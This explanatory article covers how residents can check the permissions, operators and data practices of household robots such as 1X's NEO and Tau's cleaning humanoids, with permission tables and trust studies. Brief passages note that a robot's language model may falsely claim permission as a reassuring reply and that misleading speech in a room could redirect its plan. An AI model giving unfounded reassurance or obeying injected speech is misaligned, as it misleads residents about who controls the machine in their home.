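# How Users Can Verify the Permissions and Intentions of Household Robots

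## Who controls a household robot, and what there is to verify

A household robot is a machine that senses, moves or acts in a home and is controlled at least partly by artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include vacuum cleaners with cameras, talking companion robots and humanoids that fold towels. Each comes with claims about who may command it, where it may go, what it records and whose interests it serves. Residents can check some of these claims themselves, but for others they depend on the maker, outside testers or the law.

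Suppose a resident is dressing in her bedroom when the household's robot comes in. She asks what it is doing there, and a voice from its speaker answers that it has permission to enter. She can rely on that answer only if someone with a say over the bedroom granted the permission and nobody has since withdrawn it. The permission must also cover the hour, the task, and whoever is controlling the robot. Permission for the robot to vacuum on its own does not extend to a stranger operating it from an office. Finally, the answer must depend on the permission, so that she would have heard a different answer without it, because a language model can generate "I have permission" even when there is no record of any permission.

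### The parties

A principal is a person or body whose instructions the robot should follow. The owner, who bought the machine and holds the account, is the obvious principal. Other residents may have no account. Guests pass in front of its cameras and can speak to it. The maker writes the software, sends the updates and usually runs the servers.

A remote operator is a person who sees through the robot's sensors and steers it from elsewhere. The operator may be an employee of the robot's maker or the owner. 1X, which makes the humanoid robot NEO, advertises that buyers can pilot it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a virtual-reality headset.

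The AI model may come from yet another company. Realbotix, which makes companion robots, offers integration with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A resident may therefore be talking to a model that Realbotix neither trained nor controls, unless the buyer pays for an upgrade that handles conversation on the device. The last possible controller is an intruder, who has no right to command the robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* describes the worry that a stranger could use the robot's cameras and hands to ransack the house.

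A household robot's owner may be someone outside the household. Tau Robotics, a Californian start-up, sends its own humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco. According to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*, they are Unitree G1 robots that Tau has adapted for housework, and human operators guide them. The household is a customer, and the robot's manufacturer, owner and operator are all outside it.

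### From a spoken command to the motors

Suppose someone tells a humanoid robot to "tidy the bedroom." Designs differ in detail, but the command has to pass through roughly these stages. At each one, someone can gain authority over what the robot does, or that authority can be misapplied.

1. Microphones pick up the sentence, or the app sends the same order as a button press or a scheduled chore. In 1X's launch announcement, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today*, write that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it. Recognising who is speaking is a separate problem. A guest or a television can supply the sentence, and an imitated voice may pass even where the robot does compare voices.

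2. The software attaches the order to an account. Here the owner grants authority, by adding users or by marking no-go zones, the areas closed to the robot. Anyone with the password or an unlocked phone can do the same, including a former partner whose access nobody removed.

3. An order from outside the home normally travels through the maker's servers, and so do updates, with which the maker can change the rules for every robot at once. How far a robot needs the server varies. The Robot Report wrote of Helix, the model that the Californian company Figure builds for its humanoids, that it ran entirely on processors inside the robot. NEO has a powerful computer on board as well, yet SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that it sometimes sends part of its sensor data to 1X's servers during autonomous work. 1X promises not to store that data there.

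4. The model turns the sentence into a goal and a series of steps. "Tidy the bedroom" might include opening a drawer, which nobody mentioned. Whoever trained the model has shaped that reading, and misleading speech or text in the room could in principle shift it.

5. Software should then compare the plan with the permissions. It makes a large difference where this happens. A separate program between the model and the motors can halt the legs whatever the model puts out. A rule that exists only as an instruction to the model is one input among many, and the model may fail to apply it.

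6. Control software converts the plan into movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow layer that reasons about goals, a faster one that sets joint positions 200 times a second, and a third that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. A single neural network in that last layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A motor turns the same way for the owner, an operator or an intruder, so every question of authority has to have an answer before this stage.

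The trace helps distinguish two senses of "allowed". Stated permission is what the robot may do, for whom and under what conditions, according to its maker, its app or the robot itself. Effective permission is what the hardware, software and servers actually let the robot, or someone connected to it, do. SMARTmania reports that 1X promises owners can mark a bedroom or bathroom as closed to NEO, which is a stated permission. The effective permission depends on whether the check at stage five also binds a human operator, whether the robot has located itself correctly on its map, and whether the latest update left the setting unchanged. Jang and colleagues promise new abilities with every software update, so a limit that a resident tested in March may not hold after a later update.

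### Autonomous, supervised and remotely operated

In autonomous operation, the model chooses the movements and nobody needs to watch. In supervised operation, the model still chooses them, but a person watches through the robot's sensors and can step in. In remote operation, a person chooses the movements, though software may keep the robot upright.

Makers do not label their products this way. 1X says that one of its experts can "remotely supervise" NEO during chores the robot does not know. SMARTmania describes this expert as an employee in a VR headset who steers the robot's movements after the owner schedules the session and grants access. Accounts of Tau also differ. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* says technicians supervise the AI and take over when a robot gets stuck, while TecnoAndroid says operators guide the robot in real time and the AI assists them.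 Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that the robot does not know where to vacuum and that humans mostly direct it.

Whether a person elsewhere is supervising the robot or operating it, that person can see the resident in the bedroom. An autonomous robot doesn't need that person, but its images may still leave the house. The mode can also change in the middle of a chore. For example, a Tau technician who sees trouble can make the robot lie down on the floor, which in effect shuts it off. An answer about who is in control at the start of a visit may therefore be out of date by the end.

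Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, argued that makers should openly embrace remote operation as a way for people to do housework at a distance. His evidence was that no humanoid had yet done the laundry from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. SMARTmania's account of an early press trial of NEO supports his view of what humanoids could do at the time. With a human controlling it, the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

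### Home robots in late 2026

Autonomy has improved since then. Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 model on 17 September 2026, and Market Business News reports that the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. A comparable model without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that the homes were in the San Francisco Bay Area and that the figures are the company's own, without independent peer review.

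The jump from 9% to 56% is large, but 56% is still poor for a household service. If each task succeeded independently at that rate, a family that asked for all three would get all three about 18% of the time. The rest of the time, somebody has to finish the job, and a remote operator is one of the cheaper options. Low reliability is a reason to expect outsiders to keep operating household robots for some years.

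Few homes have a humanoid robot. 1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) put the factory's first-year capacity at 10,000 units. 1X says buyers reserved all of them in five days, with refundable deposits of $200. SMARTmania reports that the first robots went to 1X's employees and that customers were still waiting. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming", with deliveries to homes promised before the end of the year. Tau's fleet of eight robots had done almost 100 cleanings, according to TecnoAndroid.

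The bank Barclays estimates that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, 90% of them in industry, according to CBS News. That leaves about 1,500 for all other uses. Production is rising fast, and Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* reports that the Chinese maker AGIBOT alone had reached 15,000 units by June 2026. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The same article predicts that early robots will do mainly light, low-value work, perhaps around the home. Some makers are moving away from the human shape. Popa (2026), in *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, describes a $7,999 wheeled machine without fingers that folds laundry and tidies up.

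Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are about ten years away from cleaning effectively. Most people who want to check a robot in 2026 will have a simpler one, such as a vacuum cleaner with a camera, but the chain of command is much the same as for a humanoid.

### Authorised, truthful, benign

When a resident asks the robot what it is doing in her bedroom, she probably wants to know whether someone entitled to allow the action has allowed it, whether the robot's description of it is truthful, and whether the action's purpose is benign. Any one of the answers can be no while the other two are yes, though she may take one reassuring answer as covering all three.

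Suppose a guest sends the robot to fetch a blanket from a bedroom that the owner has told it not to enter. The robot does so and reports who asked for the blanket and why. Everyone means well and the report is accurate, but nobody with authority over the room gave the robot permission to enter.

A robot's description can be wrong even when its operator is authorized and its actions are harmless. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. According to SMARTmania, people controlled part of this remotely, and Elon Musk did not mention it on stage. Tesla had the right to run its own robots at its own event, and the drinks harmed no one, but guests who thought the robots were autonomous were mistaken.

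The sole account holder could send the robot into the bedroom every evening to check whether his wife is at home, and have it tell her that this is why it came. The software's permissions would allow the visit, and the robot's explanation would be true, but the purpose would be surveillance. Someone can also use entirely valid permissions for coercion, which means obtaining compliance by threat or by removing a person's acceptable alternatives.

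The answers can also change as data passes from one person to another. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum photographed the homes of testers, who had consented to the camera and to the use of the images to train the company's AI. Contract workers in Venezuela, whom the testers had never met, labelled the images, and some of the pictures ended up in closed social-media groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot and the labelling company both said that the sharing broke their contracts, according to SMARTmania. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular act by a particular person is authorised or benign than to ask this about a robot in general.

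Purpose is the hardest of the three to check, because nobody can observe an intention directly. An intention here is the outcome that a system or the people who control it are working to bring about, and an outsider has to infer it from design, incentives and behaviour. The system and its controllers can have different intentions. During an expert session, NEO's software works to finish a chore. 1X wants the chore done too, but each session also gives it material for training its model. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract under which buyers in 2026 supply data from their homes. Owners can refuse, and 1X says in published answers to customers, quoted by TechRadar, that it neither sells the data nor builds profiles of people from it. None of this is sinister, but a resident who finds out only what the robot is trying to do won't learn that its sessions also supply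 training data.

### Verification and the likelihood ratio

Trusting a robot means relying on it, and on the people behind it, without checking. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. Everyone has to trust something, since even a resident who reads the command log in the app is trusting the app. Verification moves that trust to something harder to falsify, or at least to something a different party controls.

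The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is for or against a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds of the claim after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is not evidence either way.

In the bedroom example, suppose the resident initially thinks the robot is as likely to have permission as not. To use invented numbers, a robot with permission says "I have permission" 95% of the time, and a robot without it says the same 90% of the time because its language model tends toward reassuring replies. The answer is only about 1.06 times as likely if the robot has permission (95/90), so hearing it raises her confidence from 50% to just 51%. She then opens the log and finds an order from the owner for this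 room at this hour. If such an entry appears in 90% of permitted visits and 5% of unpermitted ones, it is 18 times as likely when the robot has permission. The log alone would raise her confidence from 50% to 95%, and a missing entry would have lowered it to below 10%.

The 5% figure applies only if nobody is trying to deceive her. Someone with the owner's password can give a real order from the owner's account, and the log will record it accurately, so a matching entry may have come from someone other than the owner. If that possibility raises the share of unpermitted visits with a matching entry to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and her confidence rises only to 60%.

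Two questions therefore apply to every check: how different would the result be if the claim were false, and who could fake it? Live Science reports that in 2025 presenters from the Chinese company Xpeng cut open their humanoid robot IRON on stage to prove that no person was inside. The audience would have seen a performer in a suit, and the demonstration would have been hard to fake in front of them, so this was an excellent test of that claim. It could not rule out an operator backstage steering by radio, because the inside of the robot would have looked the same.

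## Listing what the robot is permitted to do

A resident can check a claim only if it is specific enough to be proven false. "NEO respects your privacy" is too vague, because almost anything the robot did could be consistent with it. "A 1X employee can steer NEO only after the owner has booked a session and let the employee in" is specific, because one session that started without the owner's approval would disprove it. Manuals, terms, privacy policies and app settings contain both kinds of claim, and a household can list the specific ones in a common format before testing any of them.

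### The six parts of a permission

Each permission becomes one entry with six parts:

1. Who may act. This could be the owner, the robot under its own AI, a remote operator or the maker's engineers. The word "we" in a privacy policy often needs splitting up, since it can cover employees and contractors with different access.
2. What they may do. Watching, recording, storing and training a model on the recording are separate actions and need separate entries.
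3. On what or where they may do it: a room, an object, a person or a type of data.
4. Under what condition, such as a booking or a tap in the app.
5. Until when. Permission to watch may end with the visit, while permission to keep the video continues.
6. How someone can revoke it, and who that someone is.

*What your robot vacuum knows about you*, from the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, gives an example. If a user of an Ecovacs vacuum grants permission and the company's AI cannot recognise an object in an image, employees of Ecovacs' affiliates in China look at the image. The first four parts of that entry are clear, but the household still has to find out how long those employees keep the image and how to withdraw the permission. The household can ask the maker about any blanks in the list, preferably in writing and before buying the robot.

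The list should also include prohibitions, with "nobody" as the actor. It should give the source of each claim, because a promise in an advertisement may not be part of the contract. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that specifications and other information on the company's website are a general illustration of the product and not a warranty. Unless the parties expressly agree otherwise, those terms and the privacy policy make up the entire agreement on the pre-order. Consumer law may still hold a company to its advertising, but a buyer should not assume that an FAQ answer is as binding as a contract term.

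1X shows buyers its Terms of Sale only at the time of purchase. They can cancel and recover their deposit until 14 days after the company invites them to order. Buyers can use those two weeks to compare the Terms of Sale with the list. Saving a dated copy of everything also helps, because 1X reserves the right to change its privacy policy at any time and, for material changes, promises little more than to post the new version with a new date.

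Finally, the list should show who could discover that each entry is false. A resident can test a claim if a breach would show in the home or the app. An expert can test it if a breach would leave traces in the robot's hardware, software or network traffic. Residents have to take the remaining claims on trust, because the evidence is on the company's servers or in the conduct of its staff. Even when a claim can be tested, finding no breach may still prove little. If a robot enters a closed bedroom once, the claim that it stays out is false, but ten checks that find no breach only make the claim more probable.

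### What 1X promises about NEO

1X's product page, *NEO*, describes a robot that works autonomously by default. For unfamiliar chores, the owner can book a remote session with a 1X expert. SMARTmania reports that these experts work in the United States and that the owner grants them access by voice or in the app. The table below combines the product page with the promises that SMARTmania and TechRadar report. "Ask" marks missing information that the buyer would need to get from 1X.

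| Who | Action | On what or where | Condition | Until when | How to revoke | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X expert | Steers NEO | Rooms open to the robot | Owner books a session and admits the expert | Ask | Ask how to end a session early | Resident |
| 1X expert | Watches through the cameras | The room, with people blurred | During a session | Ask | Ask how to end a session early | Expert |
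| NEO or 1X expert | Enters a room | Anywhere outside the no-go zones | Owner has marked the zones | Until the owner changes them | Owner marks the room as closed | Resident |
| Owner | Pilots NEO from elsewhere | Ask whether no-go zones apply | Phone app and VR headset | Ask | Ask how to remove a user | Resident |
| 1X | Uses household data to improve NEO | Data from real chores | Owner has not opted out | Ask | Owner opts out | Trust |
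| 1X | Processes sensor data on its servers | Autonomous chores | The chore requires it | 1X promises not to store it | Ask | Trust |

A resident can easily test part of the first row. She can book a session, decline to admit the expert and see whether the robot starts work anyway. She should also ask someone else in the home to speak the approval. If NEO accepts any voice, anyone within earshot can give "owner approval". Neither test would reveal an employee watching through the cameras without moving the robot, so that possibility needs its own entry and a technical specialist to check it. NEO's ear lights are supposed to change colour while an expert is connected, but a resident has to check that signal separately.

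Blurring is harder for a resident to check because she cannot see the expert's screen. Even if it works, it hides only people, and SMARTmania points out that dishes in the sink and letters on the table stay visible. It also doesn't block sound, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the employee can hear through the robot's microphones. It is unclear how firm the promise is, since SMARTmania reports that 1X will blur people, whereas Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says only that NEO can "potentially" do so.

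NEO does not enter a no-go zone at all, so it cannot clean a bathroom that the owner has closed to protect her privacy. If she reopens the room for an autonomous clean, she needs to know whether she has also reopened it to the expert. The zone restricts where the robot may go, but its cameras may still see through an open door. A household concerned about the view into a bedroom therefore needs a second entry for what the cameras may record from the hallway.

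1X's statements about training data appear to conflict. Its founder, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that "if you buy this product, it is because you're okay with that social contract," as quoted by Road to VR. The Jerusalem Post understood him to mean that 1X would ask everyone who pre-orders to let human operators look into their home so that the company could collect training data. Yet 1X says in its FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, that owners who do not want to help improve NEO "can always opt out".

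Børnich largely resolved the conflict in the same interview. He said that NEO becomes more useful as owners share more, and that owners choose how much to share. The best reading is that 1X uses the data unless the owner refuses, and that Børnich expects early buyers to allow it. Buyers can therefore refuse to share data for training, but they must allow remote viewing to get expert help, because an operator cannot fold laundry without seeing it. An owner who opts out of training still lets a stranger see into her home when she books a session.

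The opt-out appears in neither the Pre-Order Terms nor 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which dates from the day before NEO's launch. That policy covers contact details, payments and browsing, but not video or sound from a robot. BGR describes an opt-out from "certain" data practices, so a buyer should ask which ones, and in particular whether it covers recordings of expert sessions and data that 1X has already collected. An owner who intends to opt out should do so before NEO does its first chore, because it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model's training on someone's data, as the technology lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar.

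A resident can confirm that the opt-out setting exists and that an update has not reversed their choice, but they have to trust 1X's engineers to respect it.

### What Tau's customers agree to

Tau Robotics sells cleaning visits instead of robots, and it is unusually open about the data it collects from them. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the whole visit. According to The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), Tau also logs depth and spatial data, telemetry and every movement the operator commands. Customers cannot decline the recording. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes Tau's website as saying that there is "no separate, sanitized copy" and that the models learn from footage with unblurred faces. The entries below are based on the terms and policies that KTVU and The Gadgeteer describe.

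| Who | Action | On what or where | Condition | Until when | How to revoke | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Steers the robot and watches live | Areas the customer has not excluded | An adult is at home | End of the visit | Anyone present stops the visit | Resident |
| Remote operator | Takes the robot into a bedroom or bathroom | That room | Customer opted in when booking | End of the visit | Customer leaves the room out next time | Resident |
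| Nobody | Listens to the household | Everywhere | Tau has disabled the microphones | Ask | Ask whether Tau can switch them on | Expert |
| Supervisors and support staff | View footage | The visit | A complaint, or an operating or safety problem | Ask | Customer asks for deletion | Trust |
| Tau | Keeps the video | Everything the cameras saw | Every visit | No fixed limit | Customer asks for deletion | Trust |
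| Tau | Trains AI models on the video | Everything the cameras saw | Every visit | No fixed limit | Deletion prevents further use only | Trust |
| Nobody | Runs facial recognition | Faces in the video | None | Ask | Ask how Tau would announce a change | Trust |

Reports disagree about the price, but the best-supported figure is $30 an hour. TecnoAndroid writes that customers pay nothing and provide footage instead. At least six other outlets report the $30 charge, including ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) at the launch in July. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, still gives that price on 3 December, after TecnoAndroid's article. According to The Gadgeteer, Tau itself links the price to the recording, so TecnoAndroid may have mistaken a discount for a free service. The limit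 on visit length may have changed between reports. KTVU reported a limit of one hour in the summer, and TecnoAndroid later reported recurring visits of up to three hours.

Accounts also differ on where the operators sit. In Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*, a customer who posted a video of her visit says that an operator can work from home. The Gadgeteer reports from Tau's policy that the live feed goes only to operator stations inside the company's facility, and Maxam also describes a central location. The policy is better evidence of what Tau says it permits than a customer's impression. However, this restriction applies only to the live feed. The policy allows people to access saved video from outside the facility, and a labelling contractor can view it too.

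Keeping the robot out of bedrooms and bathrooms depends on its human operator. Customers can also mark any other room, area or object as off-limits, and KTVU quotes Tau as saying the operator receives these instructions before the visit and keeps the robot out. In that statement, Tau doesn't mention software that would stop an operator who forgot or ignored the instructions. A resident can check whether the operator follows them, because Tau requires an adult to stay for the whole visit, and that adult can see where the robot goes. Closing the bedroom door also blocks the cameras' view. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the robots don't handle medication or cash, but a customer who would rather not rely on that can put both away first.

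The microphone claim shows why a claim should not be labelled "resident can test it" just because the resident can try something. The operator can speak through the robot but, according to Tau, cannot hear any reply. A resident could say something startling and watch for a reaction. If the operator turned the robot's head towards her, she would have good evidence that the claim was false. She would learn little if he didn't react, because an operator who wanted to hide that he was listening would not react either. An expert could instead examine the microphones and the data leaving the robot.

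Anyone present can end the session, but the operator will not hear a shouted "stop" if the microphones are disabled. menow.fr reports that Tau usually delivers two robots together with a supervisor. Before the visit, a customer should ask whether to stop the session by telling the supervisor, waving at a camera or using a phone, and should tell everyone at home the answer. The customer normally loses the $30 fee, whoever stops the visit, because Tau gives refunds at its own discretion.

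Revoking permission for the video is slower and less complete. Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, and it keeps service records of what the robot cleaned and what went wrong for seven years. Customers also grant a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage that continues after they close their accounts. The licence does not in principle prevent deletion, because Tau can hold the right to use a file it no longer has. Tau promises not to use deleted footage again, but says it cannot "un-train" a model. A customer can therefore stop future training on the video but cannot undo past training, and has to judge the offer on that basis before the first visit.

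### Several residents, one account

Under these lists, one person decides for the whole home. Even in a shared home, NEO's owner admits the expert and Tau's customer chooses the rooms. Suppose one flatmate books a session to clean the kitchen while the other is at home ill. The first flatmate's approval satisfies 1X's condition, but the expert will see and hear the second. The permission list has only "owner" in its "who" column, so it leaves out the flatmate with the most at stake.

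A household can add its own rules to the maker's. Sensible first rules are that only the occupant can open a private room to the robot, that everyone who will be at home must agree to a remote session in a shared room, and that anyone can stop the robot without giving a reason. When two residents disagree about recording, the stricter preference should normally win, because nobody can take back a recording once it has trained a model, while someone whose chore is late can wait or do it another way.

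That rule can harm a resident with a disability, who may need the robot's help to get dressed or reach the kitchen. A flatmate's veto would harm her more than having to wait for clean dishes. The household could let her control when the robot works and let the flatmate control what it records of him. Splitting the permission into six parts helps because the two may agree about the action and disagree only about the time or the room.

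Tau lets anyone in the home end a visit, which gives people who are not customers more power than 1X's published promises do. The fee weakens that right because a guest may hesitate to cost her host $30, and a flatmate who depends on the customer for a room may hesitate more. According to KTVU, deletion is something a customer requests, so a flatmate who appears in the footage may need the customer's cooperation to have it removed, unless the law gives him a separate right.

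Users should also test the house rules, because makers design the app around accounts and it may have no setting for a rule such as "both flatmates must agree". If the software can't enforce a rule, users should note that on the list and name the person who has promised to follow it.

### Guests and children

Guests usually agree to nothing, though a company's terms may treat them as if they had. Amazon (2023) requires users of its home robot Astro to accept its terms "on behalf of yourself and all other persons who use or interact with Astro" under their account. A dinner guest who talks to the robot is therefore covered by terms she has never seen. The clause may help Amazon settle responsibility between itself and the account holder, but it does not establish the guest's consent, because she can consent only if she knows what she is agreeing to and could refuse.

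Jang and colleagues list opening the door for guests among the things NEO can do from the first day, so a visitor it lets in is in front of its cameras before anyone has had a chance to warn her. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends short notices at the entrances to areas where robots operate, describing what data the robots can collect and whom to contact with questions. A host can give the same information in a message before the visit. The message should also say whether a person may be watching, since the IAPP notes that remote operation can change how much privacy people feel they have. The warning gives a guest a choice only if the host is also willing to switch the robot off.

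A parent can accept terms for a young child, but the child lives with the consequences for longer. Tau retains unblurred faces with no fixed end date, and a model trained on them stays trained after the child is old enough to object. Parents can limit this by booking visits when the children are out, which also reduces the risk of injury. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, told CBS News that a humanoid may fall, thrash as it tries to get up and hit someone nearby, and that people would not want these robots near a child or a baby, Attack of the Fanboy reports. A household's list should therefore include who may be in the room while the robot moves, even if the maker's terms do not cover it.

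Consent also goes out of date. A buyer who agreed to a robot that fetches water has not agreed to the abilities that later updates add. Her approval of one expert session does not cover the next, when a different person may be controlling the robot or a different friend may be staying. Entries with a definite end, such as "this visit", match what people agreed to more closely than entries that last until somebody remembers to cancel them.

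### What users understand, and what a trust score measures

People disagree about whether the exchange is acceptable. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a home robot that learns from data in their home. Of the 870 who answered, 409 were unsure about the training but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, and 340 chose "sounds awful and a total breach of privacy". Another 73 had always dreamed of such a robot, and 48 were happy with the training. The respondents selected themselves from nearly half a million followers, so the proportions are weak evidence of public opinion. But the largest group wanted the robot and had not made up their minds about the data, so a clear statement of permissions could affect their decision.

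Residents may also agree to terms they don't understand. Reporters disagreed about basic terms of both the NEO and Tau offers, including whether NEO buyers must share data and whether Tau customers pay. A buyer who skips the terms before ordering will probably understand less than those reporters did. One way to check is to ask each resident, before the first session, who will be able to see the kitchen and how long the video will be kept. If their answers differ, they have not agreed to the same thing.

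Makers and researchers may instead ask users how much they trust a robot, and report a higher score as a success. Suppose researchers lend the same robot to two groups, but only one group's app has a button that pauses recording. That group rates its trust at 5.4 out of 7, and the other group rates its trust at 5.0. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and the difference is larger than chance would explain, having the button raised trust.

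The trust score provides almost no evidence that the button worked, because participants who pressed a dummy button would have seen the same icon on the screen and probably given a similar rating. To find out whether the extra trust was warranted, the researchers would have to measure what the robot recorded and sent while it was supposedly paused. They could also give a third group a dummy button and a way to check it, then see whether trust fell among the people who checked.

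## Judging the robot by its appearance and manner

Most people decide how far to trust a robot before they have tested any of the permissions on their list. They judge it by its face, size, voice and movement, any uniform or logo, and the job it seems to be doing. The maker chooses nearly all of these, and an impostor can copy them. Several experiments have measured how such features affect people, and some found large effects from features unrelated to what the robot would do.

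### Faces, voices and attention

In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) used a Furhat, a robot head that projects a digital face onto a translucent mask from the inside. This let them change the face without changing the robot. They made eight faces by combining large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. Thirty-two people recruited from the University of Sheffield saw all eight and rated each one against five statements, such as "The robot is deceptive," on a seven-point scale.

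The participants also played the Trust Game, in which a player hands some tokens to a partner, the game multiplies them, and the partner decides how many to give back. Handing over more tokens means accepting more risk. The participants never learned how many tokens the robot gave back, so the amount could not affect their next decision.

Faces with round eyes scored 4.31 on average and faces with narrow eyes 3.75. Barrow and Moore report no effect size, but their means and variances imply that the 0.56-point gap is about half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect. Eye shape also significantly affected how many tokens people risked (p = 0.001). Thin eyebrows raised the score by about a quarter of a point, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

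Eye size made almost no difference overall, although the researchers had expected large, babyish eyes to raise trust. Participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", so the eyes may have been too large. The most trusted face, which had small round eyes and thin eyebrows, scored only 4.55, a little above the middle of the scale.

The participants were 25 years old on average and met the robot only briefly, so the result may not hold for older people or for those who have lived with a robot for a month. Still, the same robot displayed all eight faces, so the extra trust people placed in round eyes over narrow ones had no basis in its behaviour.

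People may also misjudge what influences their preferences. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes a University of Glasgow study in which 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that added different faces and voices to Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a tail. Faces conveyed emotion better than sounds did. The volunteers said it was very important to read the robot's emotions correctly, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred.

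A robot's manner can affect trust as much as its face. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) summarises earlier work in which politeness and human-like speech tended to raise trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants took turns with a robot searching for marked cubes outdoors, then solved puzzles after hearing the robot's recommended answers. The researchers warned them that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes, but they still trusted a robot that paid attention to them, even when it was wrong. A resident could easily make the same error with a companion robot that turns to face her whenever she speaks, since a robot can be attentive without being accurate.

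The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that people take a robot's appearance as a promise about its abilities, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*. An experiment at Harvard found that people can also draw conclusions about a robot's purpose from it.

### The robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) studied whether people would let an unknown robot into a locked building. Piggybacking means following an authorised person through a secure door with that person's consent. In March 2016 the researchers placed a knee-high wheeled robot at the card-access doors of two Harvard dormitories. Signs at every entrance told residents not to let others in behind them, and a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who followed residents inside.

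A hidden operator steered the robot and watched through its camera. As people approached, the robot said in a synthetic male voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If they kept walking towards the door, it added "Please!" It moved too slowly to get through the door by itself, so somebody had to hold the door or press the button for wheelchair users. For comparison, the researchers sometimes put the robot inside the building and had it ask to be let out.

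In another version, the robot posed as a courier for Robot Grub, a food-delivery company the researchers had invented. It carried cookies from a shop the students knew in a clear box marked with the company's web address, and it said, "I am making a delivery."

| What the robot did | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asked to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
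| Plain robot asked to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot asked to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguise made people on their own much more likely to let the robot in, but it made very little difference to groups, most of whom let the plain robot in anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by one another's presence and kept their doubts to themselves. In a household, two flatmates who both feel uneasy about a robot may each take the other's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

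Because the samples were small, the true rate for individuals could be anywhere from about 7% to 43% for the plain robot and from about 55% to 89% for the delivery robot (95% confidence intervals). The gap between the two robots is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The difference between entering and leaving, 19% against 40%, could easily be due to chance. All the participants came from one university, and a talking robot at the door was new to them.

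The disguise also changed several things at once. Robot Grub had a logo, a box of real cookies and a spoken explanation, which together gave it an obvious job. People who met the plain robot said they "couldn't determine the robot's intention". Almost everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies, and none of them gave that reason. The robot's apparent job may therefore have mattered more than its appearance. To separate the two, researchers would need to test a plain robot that says it is making a delivery and a branded one that gives no explanation.

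It was understandable to think that a robot carrying cookies was delivering them, but a mistake to treat that plausible errand as permission to enter. Even a student who looked up Robot Grub would have found a website promising food delivery by robots, because the researchers had made one. A robot's website does not independently confirm its branding if the same person can produce both.

According to Harvard SEAS's *In automaton we trust*, only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. That participant, who was in a group, asked, "Do you have swipe?" The robot repeated its request instead of answering, and the group let it in. The question did not protect anyone because the group did not make entry depend on the answer.

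Fear didn't reliably stop people from helping the robot either. In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that it might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it. The apparent link between fear and helping was not statistically significant, and some people may have voiced the worry only in the interview afterwards. One participant said she let the robot in to post the video on Snapchat.

People also hold doors for other people, so the dormitory residents may not have let the robot in only because it was a robot. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 US aviation inspection in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory study had no human stranger asking to come in, so it does not show whether residents trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person.

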